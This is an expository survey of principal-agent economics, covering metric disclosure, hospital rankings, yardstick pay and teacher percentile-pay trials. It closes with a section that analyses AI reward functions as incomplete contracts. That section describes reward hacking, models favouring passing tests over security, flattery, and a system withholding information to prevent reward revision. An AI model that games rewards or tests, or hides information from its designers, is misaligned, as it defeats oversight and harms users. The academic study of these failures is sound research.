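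Suppose a council hires a contractor to repair boilers. Each repair is worth £1,500 to the council and costs the contractor between £0 and £1,000, with every cost in that range equally likely. If the council offers p thousand pounds per repair, the contractor accepts only the repairs that cost it less than that, so the council's expected gain per boiler is (1.5 − p)p thousand pounds. This is highest at a price of £750. The contractor then does three quarters of the repairs and expects to gain £281 per boiler, including those it refuses to repair.

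The contractor also knows of a metric that the council has never considered and that predicts costs, such as the presence of asbestos. Before the council sets its price, the contractor decides whether to reveal the metric. If it does, the council can check the metric for every boiler and set a different price for each value. The contractor decides before seeing any particular boiler, so the council learns nothing about the cost of any particular repair from the decision.

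The table compares two possible metrics. One marks repairs that cost more than 0.9, and the other marks repairs that cost less than 0.3, perhaps because the contractor has the parts in stock.

| Metric revealed | Prices | Repairs done | Contractor's gain | Council's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 75% | 0.281 | 0.563 | 0.844 |
| Cost above 0.9 | 1 if marked, otherwise 0.75 | 85% | 0.286 | 0.613 | 0.899 |
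| Cost below 0.3 | 0.3 if marked, otherwise 0.9 | 90% | 0.225 | 0.720 | 0.945 |

The contractor should reveal the marker for expensive repairs. The council then pays enough for it to accept these jobs, which it used to refuse, and the price of other repairs stays the same. If the contractor reveals the marker for cheap repairs, it gains 0.079 because the price of unmarked repairs rises, but loses 0.135 because the council stops overpaying for the marked ones.

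### When the agent prefers to reveal

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about metrics that show whether the cost is above or below some threshold. Both assume that F/f, the ratio of the distribution to its density, rises with cost, and that F rises at a constant or decreasing rate above the single price.

According to one theorem, the agent prefers to reveal the metric if its threshold is high enough, provided that costs have a maximum, their density is positive there, and the task is worth more than that maximum, but not too much more. With costs uniform between 0 and 1, the value of a repair, b, has to lie between 1 and 2. If repairs were worth 2 or more, the council would already pay 1 for all of them, and a metric could only lower its prices. If they were worth less than 0.9, the council would never pay enough for the most expensive ones, so revealing the marker at 0.9 would change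 nothing.

The other theorem shows that the agent prefers to conceal the metric if the threshold is close to zero. It assumes that costs have some chance of being near zero and that raising the single price by 1% increases the number of tasks done by at least 1%. Uniform costs just meet the second condition. That condition is stricter than necessary, because the proof still works under the other assumptions if the increase is more than 0.5%.

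Neither theorem covers thresholds in the middle. In the boiler example, the contractor's preference switches at about 0.68. The worst marker it could reveal is at 0.3, and the best is at 0.75, which raises the contractor's gain to 0.3125. The marker at 0.75 identifies exactly the repairs the contractor refuses at the single price, so the council raises the price for those repairs and has no reason to cut the price for the rest.

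### The principal gains, but total welfare can fall

The council can't lose by learning about a metric, because it could ignore the metric and keep paying 0.75 for every repair. This argument assumes that the council knows how costs vary with the metric and sets the best price for each value.

A new metric can still reduce the combined gain of the contractor and the council, as Wang and colleagues show with another example. Suppose a repair is worth 1. Half of the boilers cost between 0 and 1 to repair, the other half cost between 0.5 and 1.5, and the metric shows which kind each boiler is. Without the metric, the council pays 0.625 per repair and gets 37.5% of the boilers repaired. With it, the council pays 0.5 for the cheaper kind and 0.75 for the more expensive kind, and still gets 37.5% repaired. But the contractor now refuses some repairs that cost between 0.5 and 0.625, and does an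 equal number that cost between 0.625 and 0.75, so the combined gain falls from 0.242 to 0.234. The economist Hal Varian had found the same pattern in pricing. When sellers charge different customers different prices, total welfare can rise only if sales do.

The contractor would not reveal that metric voluntarily, because its own gain would fall from 0.102 to 0.078. An agent who volunteers a metric expects to benefit and the principal never loses, so total welfare can fall only if someone forces the agent to reveal it. But forcing the contractor to reveal the marker at 0.3, which it would never volunteer, would raise the total from 0.844 to 0.945, the largest improvement in the first table.

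### Revealing a noisy version

The agent may do better by revealing a metric with deliberate errors. Suppose the marker identifies repairs that cost more than two thirds. If the contractor reveals it, the council pays 1 for marked repairs and two thirds for the others, and the contractor's gain falls from 0.281 to 0.278. Now suppose a coin toss for each boiler decides whether the council sees the true label or a random one, which is "costly" a third of the time.

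| | Contractor's gain | Council's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal the marker | 0.281 | 0.563 | 0.844 |
| Reveal it with noise | 0.296 | 0.630 | 0.926 |
| Reveal it fully | 0.278 | 0.722 | 1.000 |

The noise doesn't change the council's best prices. One repair in nine is a cheap one labelled "costly", which earns the contractor an extra third. Another one in nine is a costly one labelled "cheap", which the contractor refuses, giving up a sixth on average. The noise therefore helps the contractor overall, and both sides do better than they would if the contractor concealed the marker.

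Noise can also be the best choice for an agent that would rather reveal a metric fully than conceal it. Wang and colleagues find both cases among tasks whose costs follow a mixture of two exponential distributions. If half of the tasks cost nothing and the rest have exponential costs, the agent prefers some noise to full revelation, however high the average cost of the rest. The agent never chooses less noise than would be best for total welfare, since it ignores the principal's gain from a clearer metric. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) similarly finds that consumers who can prove facts about themselves to a monopolist can benefit from partial disclosure, but never from all-or-nothing disclosure.

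The noise works only if the council agrees not to look up the true labels. Once the council knows that the marker exists, looking them up would raise its gain from 0.630 to 0.722. Wang and colleagues argue that a platform has an incentive to keep the noise, because the agent might otherwise reveal nothing. But this incentive weakens once the agent has revealed the marker, so the agreement needs to be binding. A regulator that can't commit would face the same problem as in the ratchet effect.

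### Uber and Lyft prices in Boston

Wang and colleagues also applied the model to Uber and Lyft prices in Boston, collected over about a week in late November 2018. They imagined a rival that wants to win drivers from Lyft. A driver's cost is the price Lyft offers for the ride, because the rival has to beat it. The rival knows how these prices vary but has not thought of using distance to predict them. Drivers can reveal that metric. Each switch is worth 150 to the rival, one and a half times the highest cost.

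Drivers gained by revealing distance. The correlation between distance and Lyft's price was only about 0.36, so the rival could adjust its offers but still left drivers some surplus. Drivers would have had no surplus if the metric had matched the cost exactly.

The researchers then replaced distance with a marker for whether a ride was shorter than some cut-off. Drivers preferred to conceal the marker when it singled out only the shortest rides and to reveal it when it singled out only the longest, as the theorems suggest. With some cut-offs, revealing the marker was better for drivers than revealing the full distance, and with some middle cut-offs, a noisy marker was better still. In a second version, Uber already priced rides with a simple model, and drivers gained by revealing Lyft's surge multiplier, which raises prices when demand is high.

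Wang and colleagues calculated these choices as each party's best response in their model, rather than observing real drivers. The prices in the data are quotes for simulated rides, according to OpenML's *Uber, Lyft and weather hourly data*. Wang and colleagues used them to approximate what drivers are offered, and assumed that the rival's offers would rise linearly with distance. They acknowledge that real companies probably know about distance already. The exercise therefore shows that the pattern can appear with a realistic distribution of prices, but not that agents reveal metrics when the theory predicts. Testing that would require records of which metrics agents had offered or withheld. Wang and colleagues suggest that such calculations could help an organisation acting for drivers decide what to tell a platform.

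### When the principal knows what the agent could reveal

The contractor loses nothing by staying silent, because the council doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The classic model of disclosure assumes that the decision-maker does know. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who relies on verifiable information from people with a stake in the decision. The sender's message can be vague but can't rule out the truth, a definition that *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) also uses.

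Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 2. A seller with quality 3 would therefore prove it, and buyers would then pay a silent seller only 1.5. A seller with quality 2 would then prove it too, so only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers know that silence means quality 1. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom and Roberts find that a decision-maker may be able to learn everything without competing informants if they are strategically sophisticated and know the relevant variables and the informant's interests.

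*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling can fail if the receiver isn't sure what the sender is able to disclose, since silence may then mean that the sender has no evidence. It can also fail if receivers are not suspicious enough of silence. In a laboratory experiment by the economist Ginger Zhe Jin and co-authors, senders sometimes withheld information for this reason. Behaviour slowly moved towards full unravelling when receivers learned after each round what the senders had withheld.

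The boiler contractor's council can't be suspicious about a metric it has never imagined. In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper tested buyers who did not know that a product had a second dimension of quality. Unravelling was significantly less common than when buyers knew about both dimensions.

Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, use a different model and reach a conclusion close to that of Wang and colleagues. In their model, a principal buys from an agent but hasn't thought of some of the costs the agent might have. The agent knows its own cost before it speaks, and the principal considers why it chose to speak. If the principal has overlooked only high costs, every agent with one of those costs points them out, because it would otherwise get no acceptable contract. If the principal has overlooked only low costs,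 no agent mentions them.

Agents whose costs the principal already knew about may also reveal that higher costs are possible. With three possible costs, they always do, because the existence of a more expensive type increases their information rent. With more than three, the principal may concentrate on the expensive types and stop offering a contract designed for a cheaper one, which can make revealing higher costs unprofitable.

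A principal can therefore expect agents to volunteer why their work is hard, but needs another source to learn why the work is easy. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between informants can reduce or remove the principal's need for prior knowledge if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a tenants' group that wanted the council to save money would have a reason to mention the contractor's stock of parts.

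### If the agent could lie

Wang and colleagues assume that the agent can't lie about a metric's value or hide it for selected tasks, because platforms and regulators can often collect data themselves or compel agents to report it. Under this assumption, the principal can check any metric it has thought of, and is limited only by not having thought of them all.

Without that power, the contractor could put the asbestos marker on every boiler. If the council believed the labels, it would pay 1 for each repair and gain 0.5, less than the 0.563 it gets at a single price with no marker. A council that expected this would ignore the marker, and both sides would lose the benefit of revealing it. Hiding individual values would do less damage. If the contractor could prove that a boiler had asbestos but chose when to do so, the council could treat every boiler without proof as free of it, and unravelling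 would lead the contractor to report every boiler that had it.

Checking can be hard even after the principal knows what to look for. Francetich and Schipper point to evidence that the parties to procurement contracts often disagree afterwards about what went wrong. The agent may also be able to change the metric's true value. For example, a driver paid by distance can take a longer route, which the platform will record accurately. The model rules out such changes by treating the metric as fixed for each task.

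An evaluator can sometimes use an agent's knowledge without the agent revealing it. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of AI models whose developers know of important tasks that the evaluator has missed. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead picks a test at random from a private set, the developer prepares for whatever it thinks the evaluator might know about, which can include tasks the evaluator has never considered. This works best when the developer's guess about the tests matches what matters to society. The effect fades unless the evaluator keeps finding new tasks, because each round of testing shows the developer more of what the evaluator measures.

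## Ranking agents who serve different populations

A reward such as the total effect gives every hospital the right incentive, but it can still mislead a patient choosing between hospitals. Wang and colleagues show that ranking hospitals by their total effect favours large hospitals and those whose patients are easy to help.

Suppose two hospitals treat everyone who arrives, with these invented effects in extra survivors per patient.

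| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate cases | 80 | 100 |
| Severe cases | 20 | 200 |
| Effect on a moderate case | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Effect on a severe case | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Total effect | 20 | 70 |
| Total effect per arrival | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Both kinds of patient would do better at Northside, but Southside's total is more than three times as large. Dividing by arrivals removes the advantage of size. Southside still scores higher because two thirds of its patients are severe cases, who gain the most from treatment at either hospital.

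### Two properties of a fair ranking

Wang and colleagues define two properties that a ranking should have. Uniform rank preservation means that a hospital scores at least as high as another if its effect is at least as large for every kind of patient. Relative rank preservation requires the same if its average effect is at least as large over a reference population, a mix of patients that the regulator chooses. The relative property is stricter because it also covers pairs of hospitals where each is better with some patients. Either comparison is meaningful only if an untreated patient would fare the same whichever hospital turned them away.

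A regulator can achieve both properties by reweighting each hospital's cases to match the reference population. The weight on a patient of kind x at hospital k is

g_k(x) = p₀(x) / [n_k p_k(x)],

where n_k is the number of arrivals, p_k(x) is the share of them who are of kind x, and p₀(x) is that kind's share of the reference population. The regulator multiplies each treated patient's estimated effect by this weight and adds up the results. The expected score is then

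E[π_k(X₀)τ_k(X₀)],

where X₀ is a random patient from the reference population. The hospital's size and mix of patients cancel out. If half of the reference population is severe, a severe case at Northside counts four times as much as a moderate one. Northside then scores 0.275 and Southside 0.20.

The choice of reference population matters when neither of two hospitals is better for everyone. Suppose a third hospital, Eastside, has an effect of 0.05 on moderate cases and 0.45 on severe ones. Northside ranks above Eastside if severe cases make up less than two thirds of the reference population, and below it if they make up more. Severely ill patients should choose Eastside either way, so separate scores for each kind of patient would be more useful to them than any overall ranking.

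The theorem also requires that treatment never harms any kind of patient on average. Suppose a hospital's effect is 0.30 on moderate cases and −0.20 on severe ones, while a rival's is 0.10 on both. With equal numbers of each kind in the reference population, the averages are 0.05 and 0.10, so the relative property requires the rival to score at least as high. But the first hospital treats only moderate cases and scores 0.15, while the rival scores 0.10. The score arguably gives the better ranking, since the first hospital saves more lives by leaving severe cases untreated. Uniform rank preservation doesn't need this condition.

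Reweighting can make a score very noisy. If Northside saw only one severe case among its 100 patients, that patient's survival or death would change its score by 0.5, far more than the gap between the two hospitals. If it saw none, the regulator would have no severe-case outcomes to reweight.

### When the weights change whom a hospital treats

Wang and colleagues prove that regret stays at zero under any positive weights if the hospital can treat everyone. The reward for treating a patient of kind x is g(x)τ(x). Because the weight g(x) is positive, this reward is positive exactly when τ(x) is, so the hospital still treats everyone who benefits and nobody else.

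This argument fails when capacity is limited, because the hospital then has to compare patients with one another. Suppose two groups are equally common and the hospital has room to treat only one of them. Treatment adds 1 year of life for each patient in group A and 2 years for each patient in group B, and the weights are 3 for group A and 1 for group B.

| Group treated | Weighted reward per arrival | True value per arrival |
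|---|---|---|
| A | ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | ½ × 1 × 2 = 1.0 | 1.0 |

The hospital treats group A, and regret is 0.5 years per arrival. The regulator's correction for case mix could produce these weights, up to a common factor, if group A made up three quarters of the reference population. Rewarding the unweighted total effect would have led the hospital to treat group B.

If the number of arrivals is fixed, correcting for size alone is safe at any capacity because it divides the whole reward by a constant. A regulator could therefore pay hospitals on the unweighted total and publish the reweighted score for patients. A hospital that cared more about its published rank than the money would still treat the wrong group.

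Hospitals may also influence who arrives. Suppose 200 similar patients come to a hospital with room for 100, and treatment saves a fifth of those who receive it. The hospital saves 20 people and scores 0.10. If it persuades half the patients to go elsewhere, it still saves 20 but scores 0.20. It could also discourage patients whose poor prospects are visible to its doctors but not to the regulator.

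Rank is a weaker incentive than the score that determines it. Northside could let its effect on severe cases fall from 0.40 to 0.30 and still rank above Southside. Wang and colleagues avoid such calculations by assuming that each hospital chooses its policy without considering what the others might do.

### Paying a firm according to other firms' costs

The hospital scores so far have depended on an estimate of how patients would fare untreated. When no such estimate exists, a principal can sometimes use other agents as the benchmark. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposes tying the price a regulated firm receives to the costs of identical firms.

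Take two firms from the Laffont–Tirole example, with the same innate cost β, which the regulator doesn't know. The regulator pays each firm the other's cost plus 0.5, in millions of pounds. With an effort of e₁, firm 1's gain is

U₁ = C₂ + 0.5 − (β − e₁) − e₁²/2.

Firm 1 can't affect C₂, so it keeps every pound it saves and chooses e₁ = 1, the efficient effort. Firm 2 does the same. Their costs are then equal, the extra 0.5 exactly covers each firm's effort, and neither earns a rent. With a single firm, the best menu left the efficient type a rent and reduced the inefficient type's effort, but adding a second, identical firm removes both losses.

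The result depends heavily on the firms being alike. Suppose one has β = 2 and the other 2.5. Both still choose an effort of 1, but the efficient firm gains 0.5 and the inefficient one loses 0.5, so the inefficient firm would refuse the contract. Adding 0.5 to both payments would keep the inefficient firm from refusing, but it would raise the efficient firm's gain to 1, twice what it would earn under a fixed price of 2. The regulator can adjust for the difference if it can observe the cause, such as harder ground. Shleifer extends the scheme to such observable differences and compares it to Medicare's practice of paying hospitals a set price for each diagnosis group.

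The firms could also collude. If both have β = 2 and agree to make no effort, each has a cost of 2, receives 2.5 and gains 0.5 instead of nothing. Either could raise its gain to 1 by secretly cutting its cost to 1, but the other would see this in the accounts and could retaliate in the next contract. Sabotage pays too, since each pound that a firm adds to its rival's costs adds a pound to its own price. If the benchmark were the average of ten other firms, sabotaging one of them would earn only 10p for each pound of added cost, and collusion would require all eleven to agree.

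### Ranking pupils who start level

Unlike costs in pounds, test scores have no natural unit, so a ten-point rise might represent more learning at one end of the scale than at the other. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes paying teachers by their pupils' ranks among comparable pupils, which requires only that the test put pupils in the right order.

Consider two pupils with the same starting achievement and different teachers, who devote efforts e₁ and e₂ to them. Each pupil's progress is the teacher's effort plus luck. Let H be the distribution of the difference in luck and h its density. The first pupil finishes ahead with probability H(e₁ − e₂). If the teacher receives a bonus B for a win and effort costs c(e₁), the best effort satisfies

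B × h(e₁ − e₂) = c'(e₁).

When both teachers make the same effort, the left-hand side is B × h(0). If a unit of achievement is worth R to society, a bonus of R/h(0) makes each teacher work until c'(e) = R, which is the efficient level of effort.

Suppose a point of achievement is worth £10 and the difference in luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. An extra point then raises the chance of winning by about four percentage points, so the bonus should be about £250 per pupil. Equally matched teachers win half their contests, and the authority can reduce base salaries to allow for the expected bonus.

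Each pupil can instead compete against every comparable pupil in the system, with the same £250 bonus spread over all the contests. The share of contests a pupil wins is their percentile, so a pupil who finishes ahead of 70% of the others earns the teacher 70% of the bonus. Each pupil's contests count equally, so a teacher can't do better by concentrating on pupils near a pass mark. Barlevy and Neal show that the scheme also gives teachers the right incentive to divide their time between individual tutoring and teaching the whole class. The authority doesn't have to combine a teacher's results into a measure of total output.

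Since only the order matters, the authority can set a completely new test each year. Teachers then can't prepare pupils for familiar questions, and have nothing to gain by lobbying for a more generous scale. The authority can't tell from the ranks whether pupils as a whole are learning more, so it needs a separate test, with no money attached, to track that.

The scheme works only if luck plays a large enough part in who wins. If effort almost entirely determined the winner, h(0) would be large and the efficient bonus tiny, and a teacher would do better to make little effort and lose. The authority also has to match contestants well. If classmates affect one another's learning, it has to compare whole classes with the same mix of starting achievement, and it should match teachers by experience and resources too. If teachers privately know their own talent, they all make less than the efficient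 effort, though a larger bonus may bring them closer to it.

Barlevy and Neal point out that two teachers who know they are competing could agree to put in less effort. If the authority names the opponents only after the test, teachers may lobby to face a colleague whose class did badly. A large, anonymous pool of opponents makes both problems less likely. It also makes sabotage less rewarding than in a contest between two teachers, where setting the rival's pupil back by a point helps a teacher as much as helping her own pupil gain one. The scheme doesn't prevent outright cheating, and it gives teachers no reason to encourage curiosity or creativity if the test doesn't measure them.

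### Trials in China, Uganda and Tanzania

*Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that compared percentile pay with two simpler schemes in 216 primary schools in western China. Fifty-two schools served as a control group. In the others, the researchers ranked sixth-grade mathematics teachers by their class's average score (54 schools), its average gain over the year (56) or its average percentile among pupils with similar starting scores (54), and paid them in proportion to their rank. The top prize was about one month's salary in some schools and two months' in others.

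Percentile pay raised scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 55th or 56th percentile. The other two schemes had no significant effect on average scores. Percentile pay did significantly better than pay for gains, but its average lead of 0.06 standard deviations over pay for class averages could have been due to chance. Pupils at all levels of starting achievement benefited, and they reported covering more of the difficult material.

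Doubling the prizes made no significant difference, although in Barlevy and Neal's model a larger bonus should increase effort. The Chinese scheme differed slightly from theirs because it added a second contest, in which teachers competed on their average percentiles.

Loyalka and colleagues avoided setting teachers in the same school against each other. They cite a British study in which fruit pickers produced less under relative pay than under piece rates, because they didn't want to reduce their co-workers' earnings. *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China* reports on a pay-for-percentile scheme with larger rewards for improving weak pupils' results. Scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations on average and by 0.15 among low achievers.

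Some Ugandan schools encourage weak pupils to drop out before the national leaving exam, which protects the school's results. Percentile pay gives teachers a reason to help these pupils instead. J-PAL's *Leveraging Teacher Incentives to Improve Student Performance and Reduce Dropout in Uganda* describes a trial covering 302 schools and 9,000 pupils. *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2022) found that percentile pay did not improve sixth-grade mathematics overall, but raised attendance from 56% to 60%, measured a year after the scheme ended. In schools with mathematics books, attendance rose from 57% to 64%, and pupils did better on questions that the books covered. Schools without books saw no improvement on any measure, which suggests that extra effort achieved little without materials.

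*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared percentile pay in Tanzania with payments for each pupil who reached any of several proficiency levels. The trial had 60 schools in each scheme and 60 in a control group. Both schemes raised the scores of weak and strong pupils, and Innovations for Poverty Action reports that the proficiency payments, which are simpler, worked at least as well. The simpler schemes in the Chinese study paid for class averages, so the two results don't conflict. With several proficiency levels, most pupils in Tanzania may have been close enough to one for a teacher to gain by helping them.

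## Reward functions for AI systems analysed as contracts

Teachers and hospitals already have their own goals when someone offers them a reward, but an AI developer uses a reward function to shape the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour, the reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, the program learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify the right reward for every situation.

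"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that reward functions and contracts have gaps for much the same reasons. The designer can't think of every situation, or finds it too much work to determine the right reward for each one. Current training methods can't implement some rewards, just as courts can't enforce some contract terms. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to revise the reward later, as the parties to a contract plan to renegotiate.

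Gaps do less harm in human contracts than in reward functions because law and custom help fill them. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The worker walks around it, since they could lose money or their job if they broke it. A robot with the same reward ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult outside norms in a similar way.

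Two lessons from contract theory apply directly to AI systems. The first, selling the firm to the agent, corresponds to giving the AI system the full human objective. A photo-tagging system, for example, could also be rewarded for the social network's size and penalised for bad publicity. The second, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, is that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its developer can't reliably reward considerate driving.

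### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Employee or firm | AI model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a larger reward | The principal pays it | None directly |
| Right to refuse | Must gain from accepting | None |
| Goals | Exist before the contract | Shaped by training |
| Response to the reward | Usually modelled as a best response | Whatever training finds |

The first two differences remove much of the Laffont–Tirole problem, because a developer doesn't have to leave a model an information rent or persuade it to accept the job. Regret leaves out what the principal pays, so it measures loss more completely here than it did for the government's water main. But the developer still has to worry about any difference between the reward and the true objective.

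The last two differences raise the objection that a finished model need not pursue reward, or even represent it, although training uses reward to adjust the model's behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that developers often deploy models with fixed parameters, and that such models are not explicitly optimising an objective once deployed.

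Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, need only the weaker assumption that optimisation tends to move towards policies with higher reward, even if it never reaches the best one. Their analysis therefore applies to what training favours, whatever goals the model has, if any. It is less informative about a model in conditions very unlike its training, where behaviour that earned reward in training may no longer do so.

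Training that misses some policies can also hide a bad reward. In the earlier example, five policies worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 0 score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 6. If training finds only the first four, it chooses the best policy and regret is zero. A better training method also finds the fifth and chooses it because it scores highest, so regret rises to 10 under the same reward.

### Leaving out something the designer values

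*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI system whose reward covers only some of the attributes its designer values. In one example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

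Suppose the designer rewards only revenue and quality because the other two attributes are hard to measure. The results below use invented starting values and assume that the system raises both rewarded attributes at the same pace.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

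The designer sees real improvement at first, so the reward looks sound. Further optimisation then reduces the unrewarded attributes until the result is worse than the starting point. In the earlier model of a teacher with two independent tasks, leaving reasoning out of the metric meant that the teacher didn't work on it, whereas here the system has a reason to use up whatever diversity and well-being already exist.

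The loss stops at this point because pushing diversity below zero would free no more attention. In other settings, the loss can be unlimited. For example, if the designer's value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x + y at most 0, the best choice is x = y = 0, worth −2. A system rewarded only for x pushes y down to its lowest possible level. The result is worth about −20 if that level is −3, and about −22,000 if it is −10.

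Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be made arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the designer omits, under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or unacceptable, however low the standard of acceptability. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if costs and benefits add up across attributes, costs never become negligible, and the benefit of raising an attribute, relative to its cost, shrinks towards zero as the attribute rises.

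The first proposed remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the reward omits. If diversity and well-being stay fixed, any gain in revenue or quality is a real gain. But this is hard to do, because the designer would have to protect attributes that may not be on any list.

The second is to keep updating the reward. At each step, the designer rewards the attributes whose improvement is currently worth most relative to the resources it uses. In the example, these are revenue and quality at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, none has priority and the designer should stop. This works if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. A system that might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue would be safe only if the designer switched it off immediately.

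Either remedy can improve on the starting point, but neither guarantees the best outcome. Combining them guarantees it if the value function is concave and the resource constraint is convex. The designer rewards only the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, holds the others fixed, and repeats the process until no trade between attributes helps. The designer must also remain able to change the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system that expects a revision might withhold information to prevent it.

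### Requiring every improvement to be real

Zero regret requires only that the highest-scoring policy be a good one. Skalse and colleagues set a stricter condition, that increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to its owner, and its proxy reward is 1 for each room. The robot earns most by cleaning all three, so regret is zero. The pair of true and proxy rewards is still hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms 2.5. The ranking of these intermediate policies could matter if training stopped early or the robot had time for only two rooms.

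Now suppose all three rooms are worth 1, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The proxy and the true reward never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders, so the proxy is unhackable. But the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, and regret is 1 if it doesn't. An unhackable proxy never gives a higher score to a worse policy, but it can give good and bad policies the same score.

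Even this proxy fails if the robot can randomise. It gives a reward of 1 for always cleaning only the attic, which is worth 1, but only 0.5 for always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time, which is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof describes each policy by its visit counts, or how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards. If two reward functions put different relative weights on the counts, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other, and the only way to prevent this is to rule out that change.

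Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only slightly random ones, doesn't make an informative unhackable proxy possible, because the policies can still change slightly in every direction. Skalse and colleagues show that a finite list of policies can leave enough gaps between them for such a proxy to exist, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. That paper also proves that, over large sets of policies, a similar reversal is almost unavoidable when the agent has the right reward but a wrong model of the world.

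This standard is probably too strict for practical use, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts even a tiny reversal between two policies that training would never find. They suggest ignoring small differences in true reward or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes to Laidlaw and colleagues, applies to a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable only if maximising it produces less true reward than the reference policy does.

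Small errors in a proxy can still matter a great deal when an agent acts repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example in which reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even M/20 for staying at an intermediate step, the agent gets more reward on average by remaining there and never reaches the goal. The 2ε bound on regret therefore requires the proxy to be accurate for whole policies, which a small error in a single state does not guarantee.

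### Predicting which qualities a model will neglect

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies multitask theory to AI models. It assumes that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that the model responds to evaluation, and that the model has limited effort (resources such as computation) to divide among the dimensions.

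If dimension i is worth wᵢ to the principal and has weight rᵢ in the evaluation, the model behaves as if its weight were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

for a covered dimension and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered one. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to values it has absorbed from the principal. Wang and Huang don't claim that the model literally calculates these weights, only that its behaviour fits them. The distortion index Dᵢ is the effective weight divided by wᵢ.

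In an invented example with λ = 0.5, a coding assistant divides three units of effort among three qualities, each worth 1 to the user. Each quality equals twice the square root of the effort spent on it, so the best division is one unit each.

| Quality | Weight in evaluation | Distortion index | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 2 | 1.5 | 2.20 |
| Readable code | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Security | Not covered | 0.5 | 0.24 |

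The assistant concentrates on passing tests, and total value falls from 6 to 5.44. Security declines most because only the assistant's absorbed values support it. Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before deployment, using the reward model's internal gradients to estimate rᵢ and surveys of experts or users to estimate wᵢ. They explain flattery the same way. If human raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome correct one, the reward model gives too much weight to pleasing people.

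Their rule for interpreting the index needs correcting, because effort is limited and a dimension's index is therefore meaningful only relative to those of the other dimensions. Under the rule, a covered dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. Suppose there are two units of effort and only two qualities, each worth 1, and the evaluation covers one of them with a weight of 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the indices are 0.9 and 0.5. The covered quality gets 1.53 units instead of the ideal 1, although its index is below 1. In this example, the dividing line between too much and too little effort is an index of 0.73.

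The central result, that the model puts too little effort into uncovered dimensions, is sounder. Wang and Huang's lemma proves a strict shortfall when effort is equally productive in every dimension. Their budget argument also works more generally, as long as every dimension gets some effort. If an uncovered dimension got its ideal share, every covered one would get more than its own, and the total would exceed the budget.

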